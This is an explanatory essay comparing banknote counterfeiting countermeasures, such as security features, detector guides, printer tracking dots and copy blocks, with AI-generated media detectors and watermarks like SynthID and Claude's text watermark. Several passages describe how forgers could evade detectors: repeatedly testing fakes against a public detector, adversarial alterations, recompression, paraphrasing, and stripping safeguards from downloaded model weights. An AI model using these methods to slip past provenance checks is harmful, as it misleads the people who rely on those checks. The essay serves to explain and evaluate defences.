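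The latest figures, for the first half of 2026, cover only Germany. The Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeits in circulation* reports about 30,000 fakes, 4.3% fewer than in the previous six months. The share of crude fakes, printed with words such as "movie money" or "prop copy", rose slightly. In the UK, which uses polymer notes, the number of fakes doubled from 99,000 in 2024 to 200,000 in 2025, according to Retra (2026), a trade body, though the 2024 figure was the lowest in more than three decades. A note's material seems to matter less than whether people check it and how many professional counterfeiters are active.

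### How long a visible feature lasts

Canada has now been through enough designs to give a rough idea of how long a visible feature works.

| Design | First issued | Forgers copying it in quantity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engraved notes of the 1954 series | 1954 | About 1967 | 13 years |
| Colour-shifting foil patch | December 1989 | 2000–2001 | About 11 years |
| Shiny maple leaves on the $10 | January 2001 | By 2004 | 3 years at most |
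| Metallic stripe on the $100 | March 2004 | 2008 | 4 years |

The maple leaves were a stopgap, so it is no surprise that they didn't last long. The stripe is more instructive because the Bank chose it as a strong feature. In 2008 forgeries of the striped $100 spread through Toronto and Montréal, and 7% to 8% of retailers in those cities posted signs refusing $50 or $100 notes. The Bank has since counted more than 63,700 of these fakes. Professionals had copied other striped notes earlier. In February 2006 police near Toronto arrested the distributors in a case involving about 40,000 fakes of the new series.

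The national counterfeiting rate kept falling, from 221 ppm in 2006 to 34 ppm in 2011, even while professionals were copying the stripe. The stripe lasted less than two years against organised groups, but it seems to have kept most hobbyists away for as long as the Bank used it. Hobbyists had made so many of the fakes that this was enough to bring the rate down. A single figure for how long a security feature lasts therefore hides the difference between these two groups.

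The Bank has traditionally introduced a new series about every 15 years, which is longer than any design in the table lasted. In 2007 Moxley and colleagues expected it to introduce new series more often. The Bank unveiled its next $20 on 3 September 2026 (Bank of Canada, 2026), and its *Annual Report 2025* gives early 2027 as the issue date. A new $5 will follow, and work has begun on security features for the $50 and $100.

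### Who paid

The Bank spent close to C$20 million developing the polymer series. Each polymer note cost 23 cents, compared with 10 cents for the previous paper series, but lasts about four times as long. Four paper notes would have cost 40 cents, so polymer saves money on printing even if it has no effect on forgery.

Banks, shops, and vending and gaming companies spent more on the change than the Bank of Canada did, an estimated C$100 million to adjust their machines to accept the new notes. This is nearly eight times the value of all the fakes passed in 2004, the worst year, and almost 40 times the C$2.6 million passed in 2011. The change would be hard to justify on direct losses alone. The Bank argues that people have to trust cash, and the refusal signs of 2001 showed how quickly a fairly small number of fakes could damage that trust.

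The Bank of Canada does not reimburse anyone who accepts a fake, because it thinks reimbursement would encourage more forgery. Reimbursement would also remove people's reason to check their notes. The policy is hard on small shops. The Bank calculates that a food retailer with a 5% profit margin has to sell about C$2,000 of goods to make up for one fake $100 note.

### Replacing every genuine note

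A note that is harder to forge does little to stop counterfeiting while shops still accept the old one. In 2002 and 2003, Canadian police were finding fakes of a series that had long been out of use. As late as 2016, nearly a quarter of the fake $100s passed in Canada copied a design from the 1970s.

The Bank of Canada could replace the old notes because it had issued every genuine one, and most notes pass through a commercial bank sooner or later. It could hold back old notes as they came in and send out new ones. In less than three years, the old design, once normal, had become a reason to check a note more closely.

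Nobody can withdraw unsigned photographs the way the Bank of Canada withdrew its older notes. Photographs have no single issuer, and the billions of unsigned ones already on phones and in archives can't be called in and exchanged for signed ones. Cameras that don't sign will keep adding to them. An unsigned photograph is like an old banknote that every shop still accepts. A news agency could get closer to the Bank's position by requiring signed pictures from its own photographers, but only for the pictures it commissions.

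## Spotting fakes by their flaws, from printed banknote guides to AI detectors

In 2006, a Canadian cashier could check four security features that the central bank had put on every new note. Americans before the Civil War had no such standard features to check. Coins were scarce, so private banks and other businesses issued their own paper money, as the American Numismatic Society's *Mahlon Day's Originary Counterfeit Detecter, 1828* explains. By 1860 more than ten thousand kinds of note were in use, according to Mihm's *A Nation of Counterfeiters* (2007), a history of forgery in the period. Nobody could remember what all the genuine notes looked like. A museum article from The Historic New Orleans Collection, also titled *A Nation of Counterfeiters*, gives the example of a New Orleans merchant who accepts a forged $100 Bank of Memphis note and has no good way to tell it is fake.

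### Guides to known fakes

Publishers began selling pamphlets called counterfeit detectors, which described known fakes. More than eighty eventually appeared. A shopkeeper would look up the bank and denomination, then check the note for the flaw the pamphlet described.

Checking a banknote against a printed guide was slow and often inconclusive. PMG's *Counterfeit Capitalism*, an article from a company that grades banknotes, describes the last scene of Herman Melville's novel *The Confidence-Man* (1857), in which an old man checks his notes against such a guide, known as a detector. According to the detector, a good note has small red marks in the paper, but these can wear off. It should also have a tiny goose in the picture, but he can't find one, and he still doesn't know whether his money is real.

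The guides also went out of date quickly. A publisher could describe a fake only after somebody had noticed it, and by then the forger might have spent the whole batch. Forgers could also buy the guides to learn which flaws to fix, much as the supernote's makers later corrected the flaws that banks had learned to recognise, or they could switch to a bank whose notes had no entry yet.

The share of notes in circulation that were fake is uncertain, because no agency then collected and counted fakes as the Secret Service does now. The guides list kinds of fake but not how many copies of each were in use. Writers often repeat that a third or a half of the notes were fake. Early American Crime's *A Nation of Counterfeiters*, a review of Mihm's book, gives the range of estimates from the time as 10% to 50% and considers them probably exaggerated. Not every fake deceived the person who accepted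 it. Blockworks' *How fake money built America*, a newsletter that draws on Mihm, describes people in the Midwest knowingly accepting counterfeits because they had too few genuine notes.

Forgery probably still fell greatly afterwards. A government survey in 1911 found that about 1 in 100,000 notes was fake, close to Judson's estimate of 1 in 80,000 for 2023. Even if only 1% of notes had been fake before the war, the share had fallen a thousandfold by 1911.

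By then the federal government had taken control of the currency. Cameron Blevins' notes on *A Nation of Counterfeiters* date this to 1861 and credit the Secret Service with the crackdown on forgers that followed. In 1863 Congress created a system of national banks whose notes had standard designs, and in 1865 it taxed state banks' notes at 10%, which soon drove them out of use. People could now learn a few genuine designs instead of looking up thousands of fakes, and an unfamiliar note became suspicious. It is hard to separate how much the uniform notes and the policing each contributed to the improvement.

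AI detectors still have the problems the printed guides had. New image and video generators appear every few weeks, and genuine photographs have no standard design that people can learn.

### How an AI detector works

Most AI detectors are neural networks that give each image a score between 0 and 1. Training repeatedly adjusts the network so that AI-made images score closer to 1 and real ones closer to 0. Nobody specifies what to look for, so the network may also learn differences that have nothing to do with AI, such as how the files were compressed.

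The useful differences are often traces of how a generator works. Many image generators first produce a compact version of a picture and then use a decoder to expand it to full size, which leaves faint patterns in the pixels. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested the detector sold by their company, BitMind. It recognised images from almost every generator with such a decoder, but did worst on Hourglass, a generator that works directly on the pixels. Decoder traces don't fully explain these results, because the detector also did very well on two older generators without such a decoder.

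Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance as the AUC, or area under the curve. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In practice, someone also has to choose the score above which the detector raises an alarm. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more fakes.

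BitMind's image detector averages the results of four networks, because each misses some kinds of fake. One of the four had an AUC of 0.21 on a set of face swaps, so it usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real pictures. The combined detector had an AUC of at least 0.85 on all 31 types of fake in the same test.

### New generators, compression and edits

A detector performs worse on images that differ from those in its training data. Miyachi and Uys collected images from generators missing from the training data of BitMind's November 2025 detector, which had an AUC of 0.842 on them. The April 2026 version, whose training data included images from the same families of generators, reached 0.902. For video, the AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.936.

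The decline is gradual, and regular retraining can apparently make up for much of it. The April version also did reasonably well on fakes made more than two months after its release, catching 92% of the images and 80% of the videos, with no clear decline over the three weeks of the test. But that test contained no genuine media, so it didn't measure false alarms.

Sharing can hurt detection more than the passage of time does. Platforms shrink and recompress uploads, which erases fine patterns in the pixels, much as the red marks rubbed off old banknotes. On a set of face swaps, the AUC of BitMind's detector fell from 0.936 to 0.855 after ordinary JPEG compression and to 0.799 after shrinking.

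In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens to a video as people repost it on social media. They tested detectors that other researchers had built by retraining general AI models to recognise generated video. The detectors caught an average of 46% of the fakes before the simulated reposting and 1.4% afterwards.

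Partial edits cause a different problem because most of the picture is still genuine. When an AI tool fills in one region of a real photo, the photo's score may fall just below the detector's threshold. At its default setting, BitMind's detector caught only 41% to 53% of the images from four such tools, even though it nearly always scored them higher than genuine pictures. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also cause more false alarms.

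### From the laboratory to social media

Open-source deepfake detectors that had been close to perfect on academic datasets did little better than guessing on media from 2024. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes, mostly on social media or through a free checking service. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages. On average, the detectors' AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the academic datasets.

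Commercial detectors did much better. The best ones correctly classified 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio recordings. The audio figure may be too high, because when Chandra and colleagues couldn't trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it.

Retraining on part of the new material helped a great deal with audio. One open-source detector's AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91, so its original training data were probably a bigger problem than its design. Background music, which forgers often add, remained a weakness even after retraining.

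### What the best detectors catch in 2026

The best results are for images. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with images from 42 generators, several of which appeared only in the final tests. The winning team, from Ant Group, had an AUC of 0.997 on clean images and 0.972 after the organisers applied up to five distortions to each. Another team scored 0.995 on clean images but only 0.834 on the distorted ones.

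These figures are impressive, but the competition published no false-alarm rates, and a detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly when false alarms must be rare. On the 2024 social-media images, BitMind's AUC of 0.915 was slightly above the 0.90 of the best commercial detector in Chandra and colleagues' test. But with false alarms held to 1%, BitMind's detector caught 58% of the fakes. The published figures for the older commercial detector imply that it caught 71% at a false-alarm rate of around 1%.

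A detector's accuracy can also be misleading. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detectors on 100 difficult images, 79 of them fake, so a program that called every image fake would have been 79% accurate. Commercial tools did best overall, but the test included only 21 genuine images, so each false alarm changed a detector's false-alarm rate by almost five percentage points.

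The table gives the clearest error rates for images, video and audio. BitMind's results all come from its own tests. The audio false-alarm rate is an estimate based on the published accuracy, precision and share of fakes caught.

| Medium | Detector | Test material | Fakes caught | Genuine items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | BitMind, 2026 | 21 generators | 96% | 1% |
| Images | BitMind, 2026 | Social media, 2024 | 58% | 1% |
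| Video | BitMind, 2026 | 1,999 clips, half of them AI-made | 84% | 16% |
| Video | BitMind, 2026 | Social media, 2024 | 24% | 1% |
| Video | Average of seven academic detectors | Crisis footage, nine generators | 3–8% | 5% |
| Audio | Best commercial detector, 2024 | Social media, 2024 | 84% | About 7% |

The crisis footage comes from Liang and colleagues, who took 1,830 real clips of events such as wars and disasters and used video generators to make fake continuations from the first frame of each. The academic detectors did about as well as chance, since flagging 5% of all clips at random would also catch 5% of the fakes. Their ranking on an older test did little to predict their ranking on this one, so a buyer could not have used published scores to pick the best. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, did better when asked directly whether a clip was real, but it was right only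 about 63% of the time, averaged over real and fake clips. The test did not include BitMind's detector.

Early detectors of AI-written text worked poorly. One that OpenAI released in January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it six months later. Commercial tools have since improved a lot. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best one made almost no errors of either kind on medium and long passages. Short messages are harder to classify because they contain fewer words.

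### Testing fakes against the detector

A public online detector helps forgers for the same reason a printed guide does, and it works faster. A forger can make several versions of a fake, upload each one and publish whichever gets the lowest score. If a detector catches 95% of fakes, and each new version has an independent 5% chance of passing, the forger needs 20 attempts on average. Versions of the same picture tend to get similar scores, so the real number may be higher, but each attempt takes almost no time or money. The forger can also see which changes lower the score and make more of them. Forgers may be able to use public watermark readers in a similar way, which Young and colleagues call an "oracle attack".

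The operator can make this harder by charging for checks, limiting their number or giving only a yes or no instead of a score. Keeping the detector private is safer still, but doesn't protect it completely. Miyachi and Uys tested BitMind's detector on images that other researchers had altered slightly to fool a group of seven detectors. With false alarms held to 1%, it caught 71% of the unaltered fakes, 26% of the moderately altered ones and 11% of the most strongly altered ones. The people who made the alterations didn't need access to BitMind's detector, because different detectors evidently rely on some of the same traces.

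BitMind develops its detector through an open competition that pays some participants for fakes that current detectors miss. Those fakes then become training data. To do the same, a publisher of banknote guides would have had to pay forgers for their best notes before the notes entered circulation.

Testing takes some effort, and many people who share fakes probably won't bother. A detector may therefore remain useful against careless forgers even when skilled ones can get past it, just as security features in Canada stopped hobbyists long after professionals had copied them.

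### What the alarms cost

BitMind's results on the 2024 social-media videos show what screening a platform might involve. At the default setting, the detector caught 224 of 385 fakes and wrongly flagged 59 of 429 genuine clips. At the strict setting, it caught 24% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine clips. The table applies these rates to 100,000 videos, 1 in 1,000 of them fake. It assumes that a reviewer who costs $30 an hour spends five minutes on every alarm.

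| | Default setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught, out of 100 | 58 | 24 |
| Genuine clips wrongly flagged | 13,739 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Hours of human review | 1,150 | 85 |
| Review cost per fake caught | About $590 | About $110 |

The strict setting costs much less but misses three-quarters of the fakes. Five minutes may also be too short, because watching a clip closely is often not enough. Liang and colleagues' reviewers recognised only 53% of the videos from commercial generators as AI-made, and 633 of the fakes were accepted as real by all five reviewers. Chandra and colleagues' team looked for the original source of each item and consulted professional fact-checkers' articles. If that takes half an hour per item, finding each fake at the default setting costs about $3,600.

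The results are far better for an investigator with 1,000 videos that already look suspicious, half of them fake. At the default setting, the detector would flag 360 videos, and 81% of those would be fake. Reviewing them at five minutes each would cost about $3 per fake caught. The investigator still couldn't assume the remaining videos were real, since a third of them would be fake.

Investigators also have the most use for a tool that works on unmarked files, since an anonymous recording of a ransom demand is unlikely to come with a signed record of its origin. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that detectors are the only option for the huge amount of unmarked material already in circulation, and for the output of generators whose makers refuse to mark it.

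A small group of investigators can also keep its detector away from forgers and check its results against other evidence. Young and colleagues recommend something similar for weak provenance signals, which they would show to forensic investigators but not to the general public. Chandra and colleagues worried that forgers would use their collection of fakes to learn how to evade detectors, so they share it only with research institutions and people who can show that they work on detection.

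## Hidden dots and copy blocks in printers

AI detectors look for traces that a generator leaves by accident. Forensic examiners look for similar traces on printed pages. *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018) explains that these accidental traces usually identify only the model of the printer. In the 1990s manufacturers of colour copiers began adding a deliberate trace, a pattern of faint yellow dots that encodes the machine's serial number. Central banks also began putting a pattern on banknotes so that copiers could recognise the notes and refuse to copy them.

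Both measures require changes to the copying machine, so they are the closest precedent for AI companies marking their models' output or blocking certain requests.

### A serial number on every page

The dots came out of a deal between central banks and the copier industry. According to *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based mainly on government documents, European central banks feared that colour copying would let ordinary people forge money, and manufacturers feared that governments would restrict their products. The manufacturers' trade association in Japan proposed a "voluntary arrangement", which seems to have started in 1993. Each company made its machines print the dots and sent the association a list of codes every year. By 1998, about 23 countries were receiving software on floppy disks that could identify a copier's manufacturer from a scan of a fake note.

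To identify the individual machine, investigators had to ask the printer's manufacturer. *Automatic Counterfeit Protection System Code Classification*, by van Beusekom, Schreyer and Breuel, describes the procedure. A licensed laboratory extracts the code from the page and sends it to the manufacturer, which looks up the owner in its database.

The best-understood code is the one on Xerox's DocuColor printers, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, deciphered in 2005. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows that the printer repeats across the whole page. Seven of the rows stand for the numbers 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and a column's value is the sum of the numbers marked with a dot. The printer's serial number takes up three or four columns, with two digits in each, and other columns give the date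 and time of printing.

The remaining row, at the top, is for catching errors. The printer adds a dot there whenever a column would otherwise have an even number of dots. The serial number 00654321, for example, produces these four columns:

| Digits | Rows with a dot | Extra dot at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | None | Yes |
| 65 | 64 and 1 | Yes |
| 43 | 32, 8, 2 and 1 | Yes |
| 21 | 16, 4 and 1 | No |

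If someone reading the code counts an even number of dots in a column, they have missed a dot or mistaken a speck of toner for one. The leftmost column provides the same check for the rows. A single mistake therefore shows up in one row and one column, and lies where they cross.

The dots are about a tenth of a millimetre wide and a millimetre apart. They are very hard to see on white paper, but blue light makes them look black. According to ScienceBlogs' *News about the yellow dots on laser printouts*, the pattern appears about 150 times on an A4 page. At that density, an area the size of a dollar bill would hold about 25 copies, so investigators could still read the code if the printed design covered most of them.

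### Reading, hiding and faking the dots

Xerox had said that only the Secret Service could read its code. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* explains how a few researchers and volunteers decoded it by comparing test pages sent in by supporters. According to Cheung in *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*, the work took about a week once the pages had arrived and cost less than $1,000. The team photographed the dots with a $60 children's microscope.

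The code was easy to break because its only protection was that outsiders didn't know the layout. Unlike a digital signature, the code uses no secret key, so anyone who knows the layout can write it as well as read it.

Other manufacturers' codes took longer to decode. EFF's *Decoding Identifying Printer Information* (2007) only partly decodes the dates on Epson and Konica Minolta pages and does not decode the serial numbers. In a larger survey in 2018, researchers at TU Dresden, a German university, examined 1,286 pages from 141 printers. The printers came from 18 manufacturers, according to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018). Sophos News (2018) reported that the researchers found four pattern formats.

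Richter and colleagues also released a free toolkit that can read and mask the dots. To mask them, the user prints and scans a test page, and the software works out where that printer puts its dots. It then adds more yellow dots to the user's next document so that the combined pattern can't be decoded.

The toolkit also makes it easy to add false dots to a document, either invented or copied from another printer. A serial number on a page is therefore useful for finding a suspect, but it doesn't prove that the page came from the printer with that number.

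Missing dots prove even less, because some printers don't add them. EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* covers nearly 200 models. About two-thirds showed yellow dots, but none of the 18 models from Oki and Samsung did. EFF warned in 2017 that recent colour laser printers probably all add some tracking code, though not necessarily in yellow dots. It knew of no ink-jet printers that deliberately add their serial numbers. ScienceBlogs notes that colour laser printers leave out the dots when printing in black and white.

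The dots still catch people who don't know about them. In 2025 collectors examined Pokémon cards that sellers had presented as prototypes from 1995 and 1996. Many of the cards had dots that gave a printing date in 2024. A professional grading company that had certified them as authentic asked owners to send them back. EFF had published the DocuColor code 20 years earlier, but whoever printed the cards evidently hadn't heard of the dots or didn't expect anyone to look for them.

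### Five circles and a hidden watermark

Copy blocks rely on a mark on genuine notes that copiers or software are designed to detect. In early 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer security researcher, was experimenting with a Xerox colour copier that wouldn't copy banknotes. He traced this to a pattern of five small circles on the €10 note, which he named EURion because it resembles the constellation Orion. Central banks had been using the pattern since about 1996 without telling the public.

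*Identity Document and banknote security forensics* (2019), a survey of security features, describes circles of a fixed size, colour and spacing that are repeated on a banknote at different angles. Repeating them this way presumably helps a copier detect them however the note lies on the glass. The circles are there to prevent copying, so the survey is wrong to treat them as an example of yellow tracking dots, which identify the machine that made a copy.

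Image-editing software uses another method. In 2004 the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which now has 35 central banks and note-printing authorities as members, announced the Counterfeit Deterrence System. The group grew out of the committee that negotiated with copier manufacturers over the dots. Digimarc, an American digital-watermarking company, reportedly developed the technology. The group supplied it to Adobe and other software companies as a finished module, so they could add it to their programs without learning how it recognised a banknote.

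The security researcher Steven Murdoch and others tested programs that included the module. They found that it relied on a digital watermark in the note's design rather than the five circles. A note with only the circles could therefore stop a copier but still open normally in an image editor.

The system also worked only in programs whose developers had included it. In June 2004 the *Observer* newspaper reported that the EU planned to draft a law requiring computer and software manufacturers to block the copying of banknotes. The article circulated on Politech, a technology policy mailing list, with a comment that users of GIMP, a free image editor, could easily turn such a check off. Anyone can change GIMP's source code and build their own version. People who download an AI generator's weights can remove its safeguards in much the same way.

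### Why an incomplete measure could be worth having

A forger could get around either measure by using an older machine, an ink-jet printer or different software. The measures were still worth trying because the central banks needed the cooperation of only a few companies. In the early 1990s nearly all colour copiers came from Japanese manufacturers, which negotiated through one association. *Tracking dots in printers* suggests that the companies volunteered to avoid being forced. Schneier on Security's *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* quotes *Printer watermark obfuscation* (2014), a conference paper, as saying that no law required the dots or stopped a company from dropping them. Some companies cooperated reluctantly, and by 1997 the central banks' committee was collecting the names of those that were slow to help.

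Most forgers with home equipment also had little skill or patience. A teenager who wants a few fake notes may give up when the copier prints a blank page, even if a determined person could find another method in an afternoon.

A block in office equipment was never likely to deter professionals. In August 2009 Spanish police closed a print shop near Valencia that was producing fake €500 notes. According to Europol (2010), the EU's police agency, the forgers had spent more than €400,000 on equipment and several years preparing. In another case that year, Europol picked out 25 key suspects from the records of a million phone calls. Police have other ways to find a large organisation, but they have much less to go on when a teenager prints five notes, so a serial number would help most in small cases like that.

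Copy blocks also have the advantage that every genuine note of a given design looks the same, so the copier only has to recognise one pattern and doesn't need to judge what the user intends. An AI company would find it much harder to block fake news photographs, because a made-up picture of a flooded station has no original that could carry a mark, and the same picture might be meant for a novel's cover.

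The printer adds the dots to every colour page, so they don't need a fixed target. This makes them more like a watermark on everything an AI generator makes. They also raise a privacy problem that the circles do not.

### Few known arrests

There is little public evidence that either measure reduced forgery. ScienceBlogs lists four cases in which the dots presumably helped convict someone. They involved a leaker, an arsonist in Berlin, a militant Islamist and a sender of threatening letters, but no banknote forger. In 2004 Dutch police used the dots to track counterfeiters who had a Canon colour laser printer, but that alone does not show that anyone was convicted.

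Secret Service figures for fiscal 2005 suggest the dots couldn't have done much against fake dollars. Laser printers and copiers produced only about 4% of the fakes passed in the US that year, by value, compared with 52% from ink-jets. Forgers may have avoided laser printers because of the dots, but few people had heard of the dots before late 2004, and ink-jets were cheap.

The same figures show that, of the fakes found in the US, agents seized 27% of the laser-printed ones before anyone spent them, compared with 17% of the ink-jet ones. Traceable printers would help explain the difference, but so would larger print runs, so this is weak evidence of an effect.

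Police kept using the system, which suggests they found it helpful. Europol was working on a register of traceable copiers in 2000, and by 2009 it was decoding dots for other police forces and training them to do it. Police also had good reason not to publicize successful cases, since forgers would have learned to switch to ink-jets. The lack of known arrests is therefore not strong evidence that there were none.

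The effect of copy blocks is even harder to measure. Crime statistics don't include people who try to copy a €20 note, get nothing useful and give up. They also don't include people who try other machines until one works, unless the fake turns up later.

### Reality Winner and the privacy cost

The dots probably cost little. The central banks' committee told its members that manufacturers would identify individual copiers at no extra charge. Their main harm was to the privacy of everyone who used a colour laser printer, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with forgery.

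The best-known case is that of Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) who leaked a classified report to *The Intercept*, a news site. The site published images of the pages in June 2017 with the dots still on them. Errata Security, a computer security company, showed that the dots gave the time of printing and identified the printer. TU Dresden's announcement repeats reports that investigators identified and convicted Winner because of the dots, but Sophos News describes them as possibly one of many clues.

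The FBI's affidavit for Winner's arrest describes an internal audit, which found that six people had printed the report and that one of them, Winner, had been in email contact with *The Intercept*. It doesn't mention the hidden dots. Investigators may have used them as well, but an employer that records who prints each document doesn't need them. The dots are more dangerous to someone who prints a leaflet at home, where nobody keeps such a record.

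EFF made this objection in 2005. Its lawyer Lee Tien pointed to samizdat, the banned writing that Soviet dissidents copied and passed around, as an example of publishing that relies on anonymous paper documents. The Secret Service said it used the dots only to investigate counterfeiting, but EFF noted that no law limited the government to that use.

In Europe, use of the dots spread beyond counterfeiting. Police in Russia received training in the system, and by 2007, according to *Tracking dots in printers*, Europol was handling more requests about other documents than about forged euros. Some of those documents may have been forged passports or ransom notes, so the wider use wasn't necessarily improper, but the public had never had a chance to debate it. Even the 2003 proposal to EU governments for a central Europol database described the system vaguely as identifying "offset processes".

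Secrecy made it hard to hold anyone responsible. When the Dresden researchers asked printer manufacturers about the dots in 2018, most declined to comment. One suggested asking Germany's central bank and the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, but neither could explain the dots.

Much of this loss of privacy came from including a serial number. A pattern that showed only that a colour copier had made the note would have helped a bank's sorting machine reject a fake without identifying anyone, though it would not have helped to find the forger. AI companies have the same choice, since a watermark can show only that a model made a picture or can also identify the customer who asked for it.

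## Hidden watermarks in AI output

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new versions of its AI model Claude would watermark their text. It chose a mark that identifies only the model. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that nothing in the mark can lead back to a user, an organisation or a conversation. This avoids the main objection to printer dots, but it also means the mark can't help police find whoever used the model.

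A printer can hide a watermark by adding dots to the white space around the letters. Copied and pasted text has no such space, so its watermark has to be in the choice of words.

### A pattern in the choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A text watermark replaces the random numbers used for this pick with numbers computed from a secret key. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the words fit them.

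Claude's watermark is a version of Google's SynthID-Text, which *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. To choose each token, the program combines the key with the last four tokens to give every candidate a score of 0 or 1, as if by coin toss. It then draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities, pairs them off and keeps the higher-scoring one in each pair, breaking ties at random. It pairs the winners again, with new scores each round, until one is left.

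The simplest version has two candidates and one round. Suppose the model has written "The water in the station was" and gives "deep" a probability of 50%, "rising" 30% and "dirty" 20%. The program draws twice. The chance of drawing the same word both times is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. In that case there is nothing to choose between, and the word is equally likely to score 0 or 1. Otherwise two different words compete, and the winner scores 1 unless both scored 0, which happens a quarter of the time. The average score of the chosen word is therefore

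0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.75 = 0.655.

Text written without the key should average 0.5, because its author's word choices are unrelated to the scores. The watermark also doesn't make "deep" more common overall. The key favours it in some passages and a rival word in others, so on average it still appears half the time.

To test a passage, someone with the key recomputes the scores and counts the 1s. The table shows results of this test for passages in which every word offers as much choice as in the example, treating each word as one token. The threshold is set so that about one unmarked passage in 1,000 is wrongly flagged.

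| Length in words | Average number of 1s, unmarked | Average number of 1s, marked | Alarm at | Marked passages caught | Caught after an editor changes 1 word in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 33 | 36 | 21% | 8% |
| 200 | 100 | 131 | 122 | 92% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 655 | 549 | Nearly all | Nearly all |

Changing a word affects its own score and the scores of the next four words, so changing 5% of the words disturbs about 25% of the scores. A long passage can still have enough undisturbed scores to reveal the watermark, but a short one may have too few.

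Google's system needs less text than this because, in most of the researchers' experiments, it ran 30 rounds for each token, so each token provided more evidence. Later rounds add less evidence because each round leaves less choice for the next.

Text carries no watermark where the model has only one plausible next word. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Both draws would produce the same word every time, and the average score would be 0.5. Facts and computer code therefore carry less of the watermark than an essay. Dathathri and colleagues add that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, so text watermarks may get weaker as models improve.

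A watermark's big advantage over AI detectors is that its false-alarm rate can be calculated in advance. As Zhao and colleagues point out, detectors offer no such guarantee, and researchers can only measure their errors on samples. When tested for a watermark, human text behaves like a series of coin tosses no matter who wrote it, provided the test counts repeated phrases only once. In the example, an alarm set at 600 would still catch nearly all unedited marked passages of 1,000 words, and fewer than one human passage in a billion would trigger it. For long texts, this nearly eliminates the problem of frequent false alarms when fakes are rare.

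Even a correct detection is easy to misread. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the watermark runs throughout the text. If a student wrote an essay in Portuguese and had Claude translate it, the test would give the same result as for an essay Claude invented. The watermark can only show that Claude was probably involved at some point.

### A pattern in the pixels

*SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's watermark for images. A program called an encoder adds the mark after the generator has finished the picture, and a matching decoder checks for it later.

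In these systems, the encoder and decoder are usually neural networks that developers train together. The encoder slightly changes the pixels of an image to add the mark. The training software then crops, shrinks or recompresses the image, and the decoder tries to recover the mark from the result. After each failure, the software slightly adjusts both networks. It also penalizes visible changes, so the encoder gradually learns to add a faint pattern that spreads across the image and survives such edits.

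Because the encoder needs only the finished picture, the same system can mark images from any generator, including another company's. But it has to work quickly and leave no visible trace on any kind of image. The mark can also carry a short message. The operator has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the decoder reports a mark, and when the decoder should give no verdict.

Researchers have also built marks into the composition of the picture by controlling the random noise from which an image generator starts. These marks, called semantic watermarks, tend to survive more editing because removing them means changing the image's structure as well as its fine detail.

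### Quality and speed

Watermarking seems to have little downside for users. Google compared marked and unmarked answers in a live test covering nearly 20 million responses from Gemini, its AI assistant. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between the two.

The settings that preserve quality reduce variety, so answers to the same question will resemble each other more. A stronger setting makes the watermark easier to detect but lowers the quality of the text.

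The delay is negligible in the basic system. But many services speed up a large model by having a smaller one draft the next few tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. Dathathri and colleagues developed two ways to combine this with a watermark. One keeps the mark at full strength but may slow the service, and the other keeps the speed but may weaken the mark.

### The EU's duty to mark

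Companies had little commercial reason to mark text, and OpenAI held back a text watermark it had already developed. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes OpenAI's reasons. The watermark was highly accurate and survived local edits, but rewording the whole text could defeat it. OpenAI also worried that it might stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write. The law has since changed, though both problems remain.

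Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only as far as the technology allows, given the costs and the state of the art. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave providers until 2 December to bring systems already on the market into compliance.

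The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must meet the duty either way. According to the Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while other providers have to show the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

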